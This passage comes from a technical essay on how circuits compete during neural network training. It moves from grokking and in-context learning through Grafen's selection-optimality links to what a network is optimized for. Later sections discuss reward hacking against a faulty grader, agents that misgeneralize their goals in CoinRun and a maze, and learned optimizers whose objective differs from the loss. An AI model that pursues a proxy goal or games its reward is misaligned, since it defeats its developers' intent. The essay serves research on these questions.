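The two-circuit model assumes that the circuits have separate weights. If they instead share the first-layer weight a but have different second-layer weights, b₁ and b₂, growth in the first circuit increases a, which also strengthens the second. Each bᵢ changes at the rate cᵢea − λbᵢ, so with decay b₁ and b₂ settle in the ratio 1 to 0.8. With λ = 0.05, the circuits supply 0.59 and 0.37 of the output, and neither excludes the other. Their growth rates no longer depend only on efficiency and the shared error, because each circuit now contributes to the other's growth.

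Multiplicative growth also requires the layers to be balanced. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli show that a² − b² stays constant under gradient flow without decay, so any initial imbalance persists. If a = 1 and b = 0, the circuit's strength is zero but grows at the rate F(a² + b²) = F, whereas a circuit of zero strength stays at zero under the replicator equation. Weight decay makes the balanced model more realistic over time because it shrinks a² − b² at the rate 2λ. With λ = 0.05, the imbalance halves about every seven units of time.

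### Neurons that change direction

A circuit may also change what it computes as it grows. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two-layer networks with starting weights of ordinary size. The target function depends on only a few directions in the input space. Each neuron has a direction, which determines the input pattern it responds to, and a mass, which is the squared length of its weight vector. The total mass quickly grows to the amount the target requires. Mass then moves from irrelevant directions to relevant ones, and finally to neurons that point along individual target directions.

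For the two transfers of mass, the equations reduce approximately to a competition between a favoured component p and a rival q:

dp/dt = p[−λ + A(1 − p − Bq) + κ(1 − p)]

dq/dt = q[−λ + A(1 − p − Bq)]

The term with A is a shared resource, like the error in the two-circuit model. The term with κ comes from a part of the target that only p can supply. Because of this term, q shrinks toward zero even without weight decay, but only in proportion to 1/t. In the two-circuit model, by contrast, either circuit could supply the whole output, so both remained when the error reached zero. With weight decay, q shrinks exponentially. For A = 10, B = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the ratio of q to p eventually halves about every 76 units of time.

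The first transfer is selection if the members are input directions, because irrelevant directions lose mass to relevant ones. If the members are neurons, it is transmission, because every neuron turns towards the relevant directions. Later, transmission among the neurons is followed by selection, as a few turn towards individual target directions while they still have little mass and then grow at the expense of the rest.

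Zhou and colleagues prove their results for a slightly modified version of gradient flow. In a simulation with 250 neurons and 50,000 training examples, ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages.

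## Testing whether circuits compete inside real networks

In the two-circuit model, the modeller decides what the circuits are and how efficient each one is. Real networks come with no such list, and some part of any trained network will have grown more than the rest. Finding that part afterwards and calling it the fittest would explain nothing. To show that circuits compete, researchers need to do four things:

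1. Define the circuits independently of which ones win. If a researcher identifies a circuit by its large final weights, its growth follows partly from the definition.
2. Change a circuit's starting strength. If circuits compete, strengthening one at the start should help it and harm its rivals.
3. Change a circuit's fitness, for instance by making it more efficient or faster to learn, and see whether a different circuit wins.
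4. Predict the winners in training runs that played no part in developing the explanation.

A test for competition should check whether giving one circuit a head start harms its rivals, because a head start can also help a circuit that has no competitors. In a deep linear network, for example, each mode can grow to its own limit without affecting the others.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin's 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis popularized the idea that some circuits have an advantage from the start. They trained a network, removed the weights that ended up small, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. The hypothesis is that a large random network contains small subnetworks, or "winning tickets", that can match the accuracy of the whole network when trained alone.

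The lottery ticket hypothesis is about the importance of starting weights, and its experiments don't test whether circuits compete. The researchers need a finished training run to find a winning subnetwork, or "ticket", so they define the winner by its success. Training the ticket alone also removes every other subnetwork it might have competed with.

### Circles in modular addition

Ding and colleagues avoided the problem of definition by choosing a task whose solutions mathematicians can list in advance. Their networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11. The network represents each number as an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable weights, and passes the embeddings through two hidden layers of 100 units each.

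Networks often solve this task by arranging the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. The numbers can go around the circle in several orders. The circle with Fourier frequency k puts the number t at the angle 2πkt/p, and for p = 59 there are 29 different circles. A Fourier transform splits any embedding into these circles, even before training. The squared size of each component, which Ding and colleagues call its signal, takes the place of a type's frequency in a population. (Fourier frequency itself is only a label for the circle.)

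A random embedding contains all 29 circles with roughly similar signals. After training with strong weight decay, only three to five had large signals and the rest had almost vanished. To test whether a circle's initial signal mattered, the researchers trained each of 10 random embeddings 50 times, varying the training data and the initial weights in the later layers. The correlation between a circle's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85.

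They then changed the signals directly by picking a circle, enlarging or shrinking its component, and converting the result back into an embedding for training. Circles that started with a signal far above the average nearly always survived, and those that started far below it rarely did. This is good evidence that the starting signal itself affects survival.

The experiment that altered a circle is weaker evidence of competition, because it measured whether that circle survived, not how the change affected the other circles. In another experiment, the researchers built embeddings with two strong circles and 27 very weak ones. The strongest circle always survived. The second survived more often as its signal approached that of the first, so strengthening it did not displace the strongest circle.

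Some indirect evidence suggests that the circles share a limited resource. More of them survived when the embedding had more dimensions, and fewer survived as weight decay increased from zero. Without weight decay they all survived, and the network failed on new examples. This agrees with the two-circuit model, where exclusion requires decay. But changing the decay or the dimension alters conditions for every circle at once, so it does not show what happens when one circle becomes fitter than the others.

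Ding and colleagues also measured how quickly each signal changed in the first few steps. Weight decay made all the signals fall, but those that fell more slowly were more likely to survive. A linear classifier using a circle's initial signal and its rate of change at step 4 separated survivors from losers with 83.8% accuracy.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if four of 29 circles survive, a classifier that predicts every circle will die is right 86% of the time. The paper does not say whether the researchers balanced the surviving and dying groups or tested the classifier on new runs. The correlation and the altered embeddings are therefore better evidence that the starting signal matters than the classifier is.

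### Circles that help each other or come back

Several results in the same paper do not fit simple competition between circuits. When the researchers removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could no longer do the task. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and only with three did it come close to zero. A circle's usefulness therefore depends on which others are present, whereas in the two-circuit model either circuit could produce the whole output alone.

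Two circles are sometimes enough, though. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network normally and noted its two strongest final circles. They then returned to the starting embedding, removed all the other circles and trained again. The network learned the task with just those two, and faster than before. When they instead kept two random circles, training brought others back, and at least three survived. Some pairs of circles therefore work much better than others.

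In the replicator equation, a circuit at zero stays at zero, but a layered network can regrow a circuit if only one of the circuit's layers is at zero. Removing a circle from the embedding leaves the later layers unchanged, and they may pass back a gradient that restores it.

Ding and colleagues also tried to describe the interactions with Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. These equations include products of the signals, xᵢxⱼ, to represent the effect of one species on another. They fitted the measured rates of change almost perfectly, but errors built up rapidly when the researchers used them to calculate a whole trajectory. With 29 circles, each circle's equation has 464 adjustable coefficients, and the researchers concluded that the model had overfitted. A linear equation with 30 coefficients per circle worked better:

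dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

A negative αᵢⱼ means circle j holds back circle i, and a positive one means it helps. The fits contained both kinds. The equation followed the signals reasonably well even when a statistical method set most of the coefficients to zero.

Unlike the replicator equation, the linear equation can make a circle grow from zero, because the constant bᵢ and the effects of other circles do not depend on the size of circle i. The researchers fitted the equation to only the first 1,000 steps of completed runs, so it describes those runs but does not predict new ones. Still, it gives little support to the idea that the circles multiply like populations.

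He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found clearer competition between frequencies within single neurons. A Fourier transform gives a neuron's input weights and output weights each a strength and a phase at every frequency. The phase is the position of the wave's peak, and the phases match when the output phase is twice the input phase. He, Wang and colleagues prove that the frequency with the largest starting strength and the best-matched phases grows exponentially faster than the others in the same neuron.

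In their experiments with p = 23, each of the 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency, but all 11 possible frequencies survived in the network. A frequency can therefore lose in most neurons without disappearing from the network. A claim that one circuit has excluded another is ambiguous unless it is clear whether it applies to a neuron, a layer or the whole network.

### Memorizing and generalizing circuits

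Modular addition is also a standard task for studying grokking, which Power and colleagues first described. In grokking, a network first learns all its training examples but fails on new ones. If training continues much longer, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises, often to 100%.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two kinds of circuit. A memorizing circuit stores the training examples and forms quickly. A generalizing circuit computes the sum and forms more slowly, but it is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Once both exist, weight decay favours the efficient circuit, and training strengthens it while weakening the other.

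The researchers measured each circuit's efficiency separately, which gives a measure of fitness that does not depend on which circuit later wins. They trained some networks on random answers so that those networks could only memorize. To get networks that only generalized, they trained others on large datasets and kept only the networks in which the known trigonometric method produced more than 95% of the output. Larger datasets required larger weights for memorizing but not for generalizing.

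It also implies a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generalizing circuit needs weights of total size 30 for any dataset, while a memorizing circuit needs 0.03 per example. The critical size is then 1,000 examples. The memorizing circuit is more efficient below that size, needing only 15 for 500 examples, and less efficient above it, needing 90 for 3,000.

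Varma and colleagues used this reasoning to predict "ungrokking" before anyone had reported it. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums modulo 113 until the networks generalized, then continued training them on a small subset of those sums. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell sharply to almost zero. As predicted, the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

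This is a strong test because removing examples mainly affects one competitor. It makes memorizing more efficient but, according to the earlier measurements, doesn't change the efficiency of generalizing. Ordinary forgetting is a less convincing explanation, since the researchers added no new examples that could overwrite the old ability, and the fall occurred at a sharp threshold.

The researchers changed the circuits' starting strengths only in a simulation, where two lookup tables stood in for the circuits and each table's strength was the product of two weights. Grokking occurred when the generalizing table was more efficient but started weaker. When both started equally strong, performance on new examples improved without delay. When the generalizing table was less efficient, it never took over.

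Their theory does not determine what happens when the circuits are equally efficient. As in the two-circuit model, both may survive or one may exclude the other, depending on how the decay penalty grows with output.

Varma and colleagues looked for coexistence in real networks by training 200 of them on datasets slightly larger than their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling accuracy on new examples, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully, so some of the six might also have changed with more training.

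The main weakness of the account is its reliance on weight decay, because grokking also occurs without it, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest that something else in gradient descent also favours efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay, but their experiments do not test this.

### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked directly for competing groups of neurons. They trained networks that received 40 inputs, each 1 or −1, to output the product of three of them. The training data did not indicate which three. After training, they removed neurons in order, starting with those that had the smallest input weights, and kept the smallest group that still gave the same answers as the full network.

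This group was large before grokking, but afterwards, in five runs, it contained only six or eight of the 1,000 neurons. Those neurons had been about as large as the others until shortly before the network generalized, when they grew rapidly and most of the others shrank. The remaining neurons also became worse at reproducing the network's answers on new examples.

The method makes part of this apparent competition inevitable, because the researchers chose the neurons with the largest weights at the end of training and then found that those neurons had grown more than the rest. The timing is more informative, because choosing neurons this way does not require their growth to coincide with the change in accuracy. The experiments did not strengthen or weaken the group in advance, so they do not show whether its growth caused the other neurons to shrink or whether weight decay would have shrunk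 them anyway.

The winning circuits also used more neurons than necessary. Merrill and colleagues describe a four-neuron circuit that computes the same function, but none of their networks learned it. This does not show that selection failed, because a circuit with fewer neurons need not have smaller weights, and training may never have produced the four-neuron version.

*The Heuristic Core* (2024) tested the idea that subnetworks compete inside a pretrained language model. It found subnetworks that performed equally well on familiar data but differently on new kinds, as the idea predicts. However, all the subnetworks that generalized shared a set of attention heads, the components that move information between words. On their own, these heads implemented simple rules of thumb that did not generalize. The network therefore seems to have built its better solution on the simple one instead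 of replacing it.

### Competing ways to learn from a prompt

Language models can often pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In some small models, this ability appears early in training and later fades, which suggests that another way of solving the task takes over.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied this with sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on between 4 and 2,048 different chains and defined four algorithms that it might use:

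| What the algorithm uses | Counts of single states | Counts of successive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | Uni-Inf | Bi-Inf |
| The prompt and memories of the training chains | Uni-Ret | Bi-Ret |

After the sequence A B A B A, for example, Uni-Inf gives A the highest probability because A is the most common state. Bi-Inf gives B the highest probability because B has followed A every time. The two algorithms with memory use the same counts to estimate which training chains the prompt most resembles.

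At each stage of training, the researchers found the mixture of the four algorithms that best matched the network's predictions. With 64 training chains, the network went from Uni-Inf to Bi-Inf and then, after about 1,000 steps, gradually to Bi-Ret, which is better on familiar chains and worse on new ones. Using mixtures fitted only to familiar chains, the researchers correctly predicted when performance on new chains would improve and when it would worsen.

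Park and colleagues call this competition, but their method forces the shares of the four algorithms to add up to one. If two circuits both start at a strength of 1 and grow to 6 and 3, the second circuit's share falls from a half to a third even though its strength has tripled. A falling share therefore does not show that one circuit weakened another.

Changing the network and the data gives better evidence. When the network was made four times as wide, it took 16 times as many chains for Bi-Inf to appear. Park and colleagues infer that memorizing is faster in a wider network, so it outcompetes Bi-Inf more often. They also changed the input format so that each symbol included the latest transition. This made pairs easier to count, and Uni-Ret disappeared.

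*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) changes a circuit's learning speed more directly. Networks memorized their training data when its diversity was below a threshold of about 94. Above the threshold, they developed an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what came next. The researchers then reweighted the generalizing circuit's gradients so that only this circuit learned more slowly, and the threshold shifted. This is good evidence that the outcome depends partly on which circuit forms first.

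### Strategies that compete and cooperate

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) tests for both competition and cooperation between two strategies in a small transformer. Each prompt contained two handwritten characters with numerical labels, followed by a third character for the model to label. One of the first two was always of the same kind as the third.

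Suppose the prompt pairs one character with 24 and another with 25, and the third character is a new drawing of the first. With in-context learning, the network finds the matching drawing and copies its label. With what the paper calls context-constrained in-weights learning, the network uses the association it learned in training between this character and 24, then copies 24 from the prompt. If the researchers swap the two labels in the prompt, in-context learning gives 25 and the other strategy still gives 24, so they can tell which one dominates.

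In-context learning dominated early in training, and the memory-based strategy later replaced it. Both strategies used the same second layer. When the researchers inserted the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very start. The switch happened in the first layer, where attention heads went from attending to the previous symbol to attending to the current one.

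The switch counts as selection if the members of the population are strategies, because one strategy gained at the other's expense. But the attention heads themselves changed function, so the same switch counts as transmission if the members are heads.

The two strategies also cooperate through the shared layer. When the researchers used data that only in-context learning could solve, the network learned very slowly, even though the rival strategy was no longer useful. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had learned the memory-based strategy. A second layer from a network trained only on the memory-based strategy also helped, but only if taken from the middle of that training. Earlier layers had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialized.

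Training the memory-based strategy first could also prevent in-context learning from appearing. The researchers first trained networks on data that only the memory-based strategy could solve, then switched to data that allowed both strategies. In-context learning still appeared and then faded when the initial training was short, but never appeared when it was long. This experiment strengthened one strategy and measured the effect on the other, so it provides the evidence of competition that altering the embeddings in modular addition did not.

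Singh and colleagues summarized these interactions in a small mathematical model with two shared components and one separate component for each strategy. The model includes a penalty when both separate components are large, so competition is built in and the model cannot be evidence for it. But it led to the useful prediction that in-context learning should persist if it forms faster than the other strategy and performs just as well in the end.

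To test this, the researchers made one drawing in the prompt identical to the drawing the network had to label. This made matching easier without changing the link between characters and labels in memory. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network, but the original strategy fades so slowly there that the comparison run had not finished changing.

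Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, used a simplified transformer to study how starting weights determine which in-context circuit wins. They prove that when the starting weights have a certain simple structure, a few interpretable quantities fully describe training. Researchers can therefore define the rival circuits in advance and vary their starting strengths. Sharp boundaries separate the starting points that lead to different winners, so a tiny change near a boundary can reverse the outcome. The proof covers only networks that start with this structure, and the evidence that other networks approach it is experimental.

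### How the main studies score

| Study | Circuits defined independently | Starting strength changed | Fitness changed | Prediction on unseen runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Yes, by Fourier frequency | Yes | Only conditions for all circles at once | Survival rates, but not individual winners |
| Varma and colleagues | Yes, in separately trained networks | Only in a simulation | Yes, through dataset size | Yes, for ungrokking |
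| Merrill and colleagues | No | No | No | No |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, as algorithms | No | Partly, through the format of the data | Only for new data in the same runs |
| Singh and colleagues | Yes, by behaviour | Yes, through earlier training | Yes, by matching the drawings | Yes, for which strategy persists |

Only Singh and colleagues meet all four requirements, though they predict which strategy will usually persist, not the result of each run. Their study also has the clearest evidence of cooperation. Circuits therefore do compete in at least some small transformers, but the replicator equation leaves out an important part of how those circuits develop.

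### Larger language models

In larger models, circuits are difficult even to define. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. To check whether a circuit mattered, the researchers disabled it and compared the damage with that from disabling a random set of components of equal capacity.

Late in training on a multiple-choice task about colours, disabling a circuit chosen from the top 30% of components cut accuracy from 93–98% to 28–30%, while disabling a random set of components cut it to 38–63%. When the circuit was chosen from only the top 10%, disabling the random set lowered accuracy as much as disabling the circuit. A researcher tracking the growth of that smaller circuit might therefore be tracking something no more important to the task than an arbitrary part of the network.

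A circuit's importance can also change late in training. The same study measured how much the model needed the circuit to work out which person in a sentence receives something. This measure was 50–70% for most of training, then fell to 9–13% after the final stage, which used a different mixture of data. The drop is consistent with another circuit replacing the first, but also with the same ability spreading across more of the network.

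*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found a reversal much earlier in training. In the Pythia language models, accuracy on one behaviour dropped below chance within the first 3,000 steps and then recovered, and components changed their effect on the answer as this happened. In the 160-million-weight version, accuracy fell even as the model's overall loss kept improving. Similar reversals occurred in GPT-2 and OLMo models, though the same circuits may not be responsible in each. So a circuit found in a finished model can differ from the one that produced the same behaviour earlier, but observing the change does not show that the two competed.

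*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) gave a head start to a circuit for recalling earlier parts of a document. The researchers selected 1.2 billion tokens, or word pieces, of text that would help a model form this circuit, and trained the model on them first without changing the total set of training data. The model still had an advantage on validation data after 100 billion tokens, which suggests that early circuit growth can have lasting effects well beyond toy tasks. To test for competition, the researchers would also have to identify a rival circuit and show that the head start weakened it.

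## Judging what a trained network was optimized for

The phrase "optimized for" can refer to the quantity that the update rule follows, the quantity that the outcome of training maximizes, or a goal that the network represents and uses to choose its outputs. Selection models help identify each of these to a different degree, but knowing which circuit outgrew its rivals does not settle what the finished network is optimized for.

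### The quantity that training follows

In a selection model, fitness depends on the quantity that training follows, which is the loss plus any penalty in the update. This can be useful to remember when that quantity differs from the one the engineers had in mind. For example, when Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards for Python problems, an answer's fitness was the faulty grader's score, whether or not the program worked.

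The finished network may contain no trace of this quantity. With targets of 2 and 4 and a weight decay of 0.5, the toy weight from the first section settles at 2. A weight trained without decay on targets of 1 and 3 also settles at 2, so nobody could work out from the final number which loss produced it.

Steven Byrnes makes a similar point about reinforcement learning in an answer to CuriousApe11. A model trained on a reward function need not have the goal of maximizing that reward, or even know what the reward function is. A large language model may well know something about its reward function, since its training text probably includes descriptions of how companies train such models. But we cannot tell from the update rule whether the model uses that knowledge to choose its outputs.

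### Grafen's link between selection and maximization

The Price equation holds whether fitness is rising or falling, so it cannot guarantee that anything reaches a maximum. Grafen (2002), in *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program*, calls it an "after-the-fact accounting scheme" that leaves out who controls what. Suppose an animal raises its own relative fitness by taking food from its siblings. Its gain adds to the covariance between fitness and a gene for taking food, but its siblings often carry the same gene, and their losses reduce the covariance. The gene may therefore become rarer even though each animal benefits from the food it takes. The equation gives the correct total, but we cannot use it alone to work out what an individual should do to be favoured by selection.

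Grafen's Formal Darwinism project connects the mathematics behind two views of selection. Many field biologists assume that organisms behave as if they were maximizing their fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that selection guarantees this. One piece of mathematics is the Price equation for gene frequencies, without the transmission term. The other is an optimization programme, which economists use to describe rational choice. Here it consists of a set of available phenotypes (bodies and behaviours) and a function that gives the fitness of each. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, notes that writing out the programme lets biologists discuss the optimization problem without claiming that a population has solved it.

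The links between the two depend on a pair of conditions. A population has scope for selection if some possible gene, or weighted combination of genes, would change in frequency. It has potential for selection if some available phenotype would spread once an individual had it. Grafen proves the following:

| State of the population | Scope for selection | Potential for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the best available phenotype | No | No |
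| Everyone is equally fit, but a better phenotype is available | No | Yes |
| Individuals differ in fitness | Yes | The links leave this open |

In the last case, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness. A fourth link is the converse of the first row. If a population has neither scope nor potential for selection, every individual in it has the best available phenotype.

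The proofs assume that there is no mutation, inheritance is fair, and every individual faces the same problem. The 2002 version also excludes social behaviour and cases where an individual's fitness depends on how common its type is. Grafen later extended the links to social behaviour by replacing an individual's own fitness with inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives.

Grimmer describes the project as a proof that natural selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing their fitness. The links are weaker, because they concern a population in a given state and not where selection will take it.

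### Objections and Grafen's replies

Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard difficult case. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, people with no copies lack it, and people with two copies have severe anaemia. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three groups have fitnesses of 1, 0.9 and 0.2. Selection then brings the gene to a stable frequency of 11%. At that frequency, only about 20% of newborns have one copy, the fittest combination, and that share never rises because parents with one copy pass on the gene only half the time.

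Grafen's links hold in this population. Its members differ in fitness, so it has scope for selection, but only because the definition of that term counts genes that nobody carries. The frequencies of the actual genes do not change. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, conclude that the links cannot justify field biologists' assumption, since the links would still hold in a world where genetic constraints kept most organisms far from their best phenotype. The assumption depends on the empirical claims that a wide range of phenotypes is available and that the genetic system allows the best one to take over.

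Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims about fitness maximization that people conflate. They differ in whether they concern the mean fitness of a population or each individual's choice of phenotype, and in whether they concern where evolution stops or which way it is heading. Birch argues that Grafen's links establish none of the four. The sickle-cell population is stable even though it has scope for selection. A population in which everyone had one copy of the gene would have no scope or potential for selection, but it would not be stable, because half of the next generation would have zero or two copies. The links also hold in rock-paper-scissors games, where the population cycles without improving.

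Population geneticists had shown many times that mean fitness can fall under selection. Grafen (2008) gives these older counterexamples a good reply, that field biologists were always making a claim about what an individual animal could do, not about the average state of a population. The reply does not help with sickle-cell anaemia, where most individuals have a worse phenotype than the best one available.

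Okasha and Paternotte report that Grafen calls such cases exceptional, and they ask how he knows this, given that interactions between genes are common. They argue that if research that assumes maximization has been successful, that success, rather than the links, justifies the assumption. Birch reports that Grafen has also admitted that these cases may "call into question the meaning and value of the links".

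In his reply to the commentaries on *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen rejects all claims of serious technical error but leaves open whether an optimization programme is the right way to represent biological design. He welcomes Okasha and Paternotte's suggestion that biologists could treat the links as axioms that any definition of fitness must satisfy. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later paper in the project, derives a more general Price equation but no new results on maximization, in the hope that someone will find a more direct argument.

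Nobody has found a mistake in Grafen's proofs, but the critics are right that the proofs do not show that selection produces a maximum, which is the point that matters for trained networks. *The purpose of adaptation* defends a more modest view, in which organisms look as though their purpose were to maximize fitness but need not fully succeed. This view fits the evidence better, though it no longer guarantees that fitness is maximized.

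### What carries over to training

Gradient descent avoids some of the difficulties because a network has no paired genes that separate in each generation, and in ordinary training the loss is a fixed function of the weights. If the steps are short enough, the loss falls until the gradient is zero, which makes it a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only move in one direction. Grafen argues in *The formal darwinism project in outline* that such functions do not represent what biologists mean by fitness maximization. The guarantee for gradient descent comes from calculus and does not depend on the Price equation or Grafen's links.

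The guarantee is also limited because it assumes that the slope stays the same throughout the step. With the loss θ²/2 and a learning rate of 2.5, a step from θ = 1 should lower the loss by 2.5 under that assumption. Instead, the weight moves to −1.5 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.125. Birch finds the same limitation in Fisher's fundamental theorem, which describes how mean fitness would change if the average effects of genes stayed fixed. Selection often changes those effects.

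Training can also stop at a point that is not a minimum. If both weights of a two-layer circuit are exactly zero, the gradient is zero, however large the error.

Grafen's framework fits most closely when the population is a language model's possible answers to one prompt and each answer's reward is fixed. If all the answers that the model ever gives earn the same reward, their probabilities do not change, even if a better answer exists. In Grafen's terms, there is potential for selection but no scope for it. Engineers call this an exploration problem, because reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that the model never tries.

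Across many prompts, shared weights have an effect like that of the sickle-cell gene. In the earlier example, two prompts shared one weight, and the network could not give the best answer to both. Continued training moves the probability of the rewarded answer towards 1 for prompt B and towards 0 for prompt A.

The guarantee for gradient descent also fails when the loss depends on the network's own behaviour, as in self-play, where a network trains against copies of itself. Biologists call the corresponding situation frequency-dependent selection. Sarkar argues in *Formal Darwinism* that this kind of selection typically does not maximize mean fitness and is unlikely to maximize anything closely related to it.

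Birch's suggestion is more useful for training than any of the general theorems. Biologists could work out the conditions under which selection maximizes fitness and check whether a particular trait evolved under them, instead of looking for a law that selection always maximizes fitness. The same can be done for a training run. Researchers can name a quantity, test whether the gradient is close to zero, and compare the quantity's final value with the values from other runs or known solutions. If no other solution does noticeably better, they have some evidence that training maximized that quantity on the training data.

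Even then, they would not have found a goal inside the network. Birch points out that biologists who treat organisms as maximizing agents do not assume that the organisms reason. A plant can grow as if it were trying to catch as much light as possible without representing light or anything else.

### Selection of objects and selection for properties

The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* helps clarify the third sense of "optimized for". His 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* describes a toy containing balls of several sizes. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are all green, fall through a series of holes to the bottom. There has been selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, because size caused the balls to fall through and colour did not.

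We cannot tell from the selection term which property mattered, as with the gold and silver in Price's prospector example. We can find out with an experiment, such as painting a large ball green and seeing whether it falls through. Biologists call the increase in greenness a correlated response.

Suppose a network has to turn left or right towards an exit, in a simpler version of the earlier maze example. It receives a signal x, which is 1 if the exit is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. It also receives a signal y from a green door, which is always beside the exit in training. The door is bright, so y is twice as strong as x, at 2 or −2. The network's output is ax + by, and the loss is half the squared difference between the output and x.

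In training, y always equals 2x, so the loss is (a + 2b − 1)²/2. Any weights with a + 2b = 1 make the loss zero. The network with a = 1 and b = 0 uses only the exit, and the one with a = 0 and b = 0.5 uses only the door.

For imagined mutants around a network with both weights at zero, the selection term is twice as large for the door weight as for the exit weight. Gradient flow from that point ends at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, where the door signal supplies 80% of the output. If the exit is on the right and an experimenter moves the door to the left, the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the network turns left, towards the door.

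In this case, training selected for turning towards the exit, because the loss depends on whether the output matches the exit's direction, and an engineer could repaint every door without changing the correct answers. The network it selected, however, mostly follows doors. Sober's distinction lets us identify the property that caused a network to do well, here a kind of behaviour, but not what the network uses to produce that behaviour, since following the door also produces turns towards the exit.

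A causal claim is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about goals. Someone who shows that turning towards the exit caused low loss has shown more than a covariance, but has not shown that the network represents exits.

### Equally fit networks

If fitness depends only on a network's outputs on the training data, two networks with identical outputs on those data have identical fitness, so under the replicator equation the ratio of their frequencies stays constant. Suppose two such types, exit-followers and door-followers, make up 0.1% and 0.4% of an imagined starting population, and all the other networks do badly. Selection removes the others, leaving 20% exit-followers and 80% door-followers. Selection explains why the survivors perform well, but their one-to-four ratio comes from the starting population.

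This argument has limits. Weight decay favours networks with smaller weights, so it can separate networks that behave identically, as in the work on circuit efficiency. Engineers can also train on a model's written reasoning or internal activations, and networks with the same outputs may then differ in fitness. The update rule may also not follow the replicator equation. In the mixture that Barzdukas and colleagues analysed, the more common of two equally rewarded policies increased its lead. None of these effects favours a network because it has the right goal, unless the engineers can measure goals directly.

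Different networks also rarely behave identically on all the training data. In the maze example, suppose the door is on the opposite side from the exit in 2% of the training mazes. Only a = 1 and b = 0 now gives a perfect score, so gradient flow eventually produces an exit-follower. The network masters the ordinary mazes within about one unit of time, but it follows the door in the unusual ones until about time 7. An engineer who stopped training between those times would have a door-follower that was right in 98% of the training mazes.

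### The CoinRun agents

Langosco, Koch and colleagues give the best-known real example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles, and rewarded them for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

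During training, an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to reach the end would have earned the same reward. Agents pursued the wrong goal less often when researchers placed the coin at random in some training levels. We would expect this if selection can separate two goals only when they earn different rewards in training.

The experiment shows that the agents were not reliably pursuing the coin, but it does not show what they were pursuing instead. An agent might represent the end of the level and head for it, or it might just have a habit of moving right. Researchers have to look inside the network or test it in more situations to tell which is true.

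Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did both in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied an agent from the same line of work, which had learned to reach cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. They found eleven channels, or sets of activations, that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly redirect the agent to other places by changing them. The agent also tended to go to the top right corner, and whether it went there or to the cheese depended on the situation.

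This is much better evidence of a goal than a selection term could be, because the researchers identified something that encoded a target and showed that it influenced behaviour. But this small network had several targets, and the experimenters could control it only partly, so asking what the network's goal is seems too simple.

### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had given a general account of how such mismatches could arise. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities and scores them against an objective that it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so. A trained network could be like the bottle cap, or it could be an optimizer itself. If it is an optimizer,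 its objective might differ from the loss and still lead to good performance in training.

They suggest that training may favour networks of this kind because a fairly compact search procedure can handle many situations. This would be selection for the ability to search. The equal-fitness argument still applies to the objective, since two optimizers with different objectives may make the same choices on all the training data.

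The definition is arguably too narrow. The CoinRun agents competently pursued the wrong thing, and researchers could establish this without showing that the agents searched through possible plans. A dangerous system might also have goals that are spread over many parts of the network and never appear as a single objective. But the narrow definition gives researchers something specific to look for, and it excludes bottle caps. It seems best to treat explicit search as one way a network can have a goal, and researchers would have to demonstrate that search in each case.

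### Reward as a cause of change

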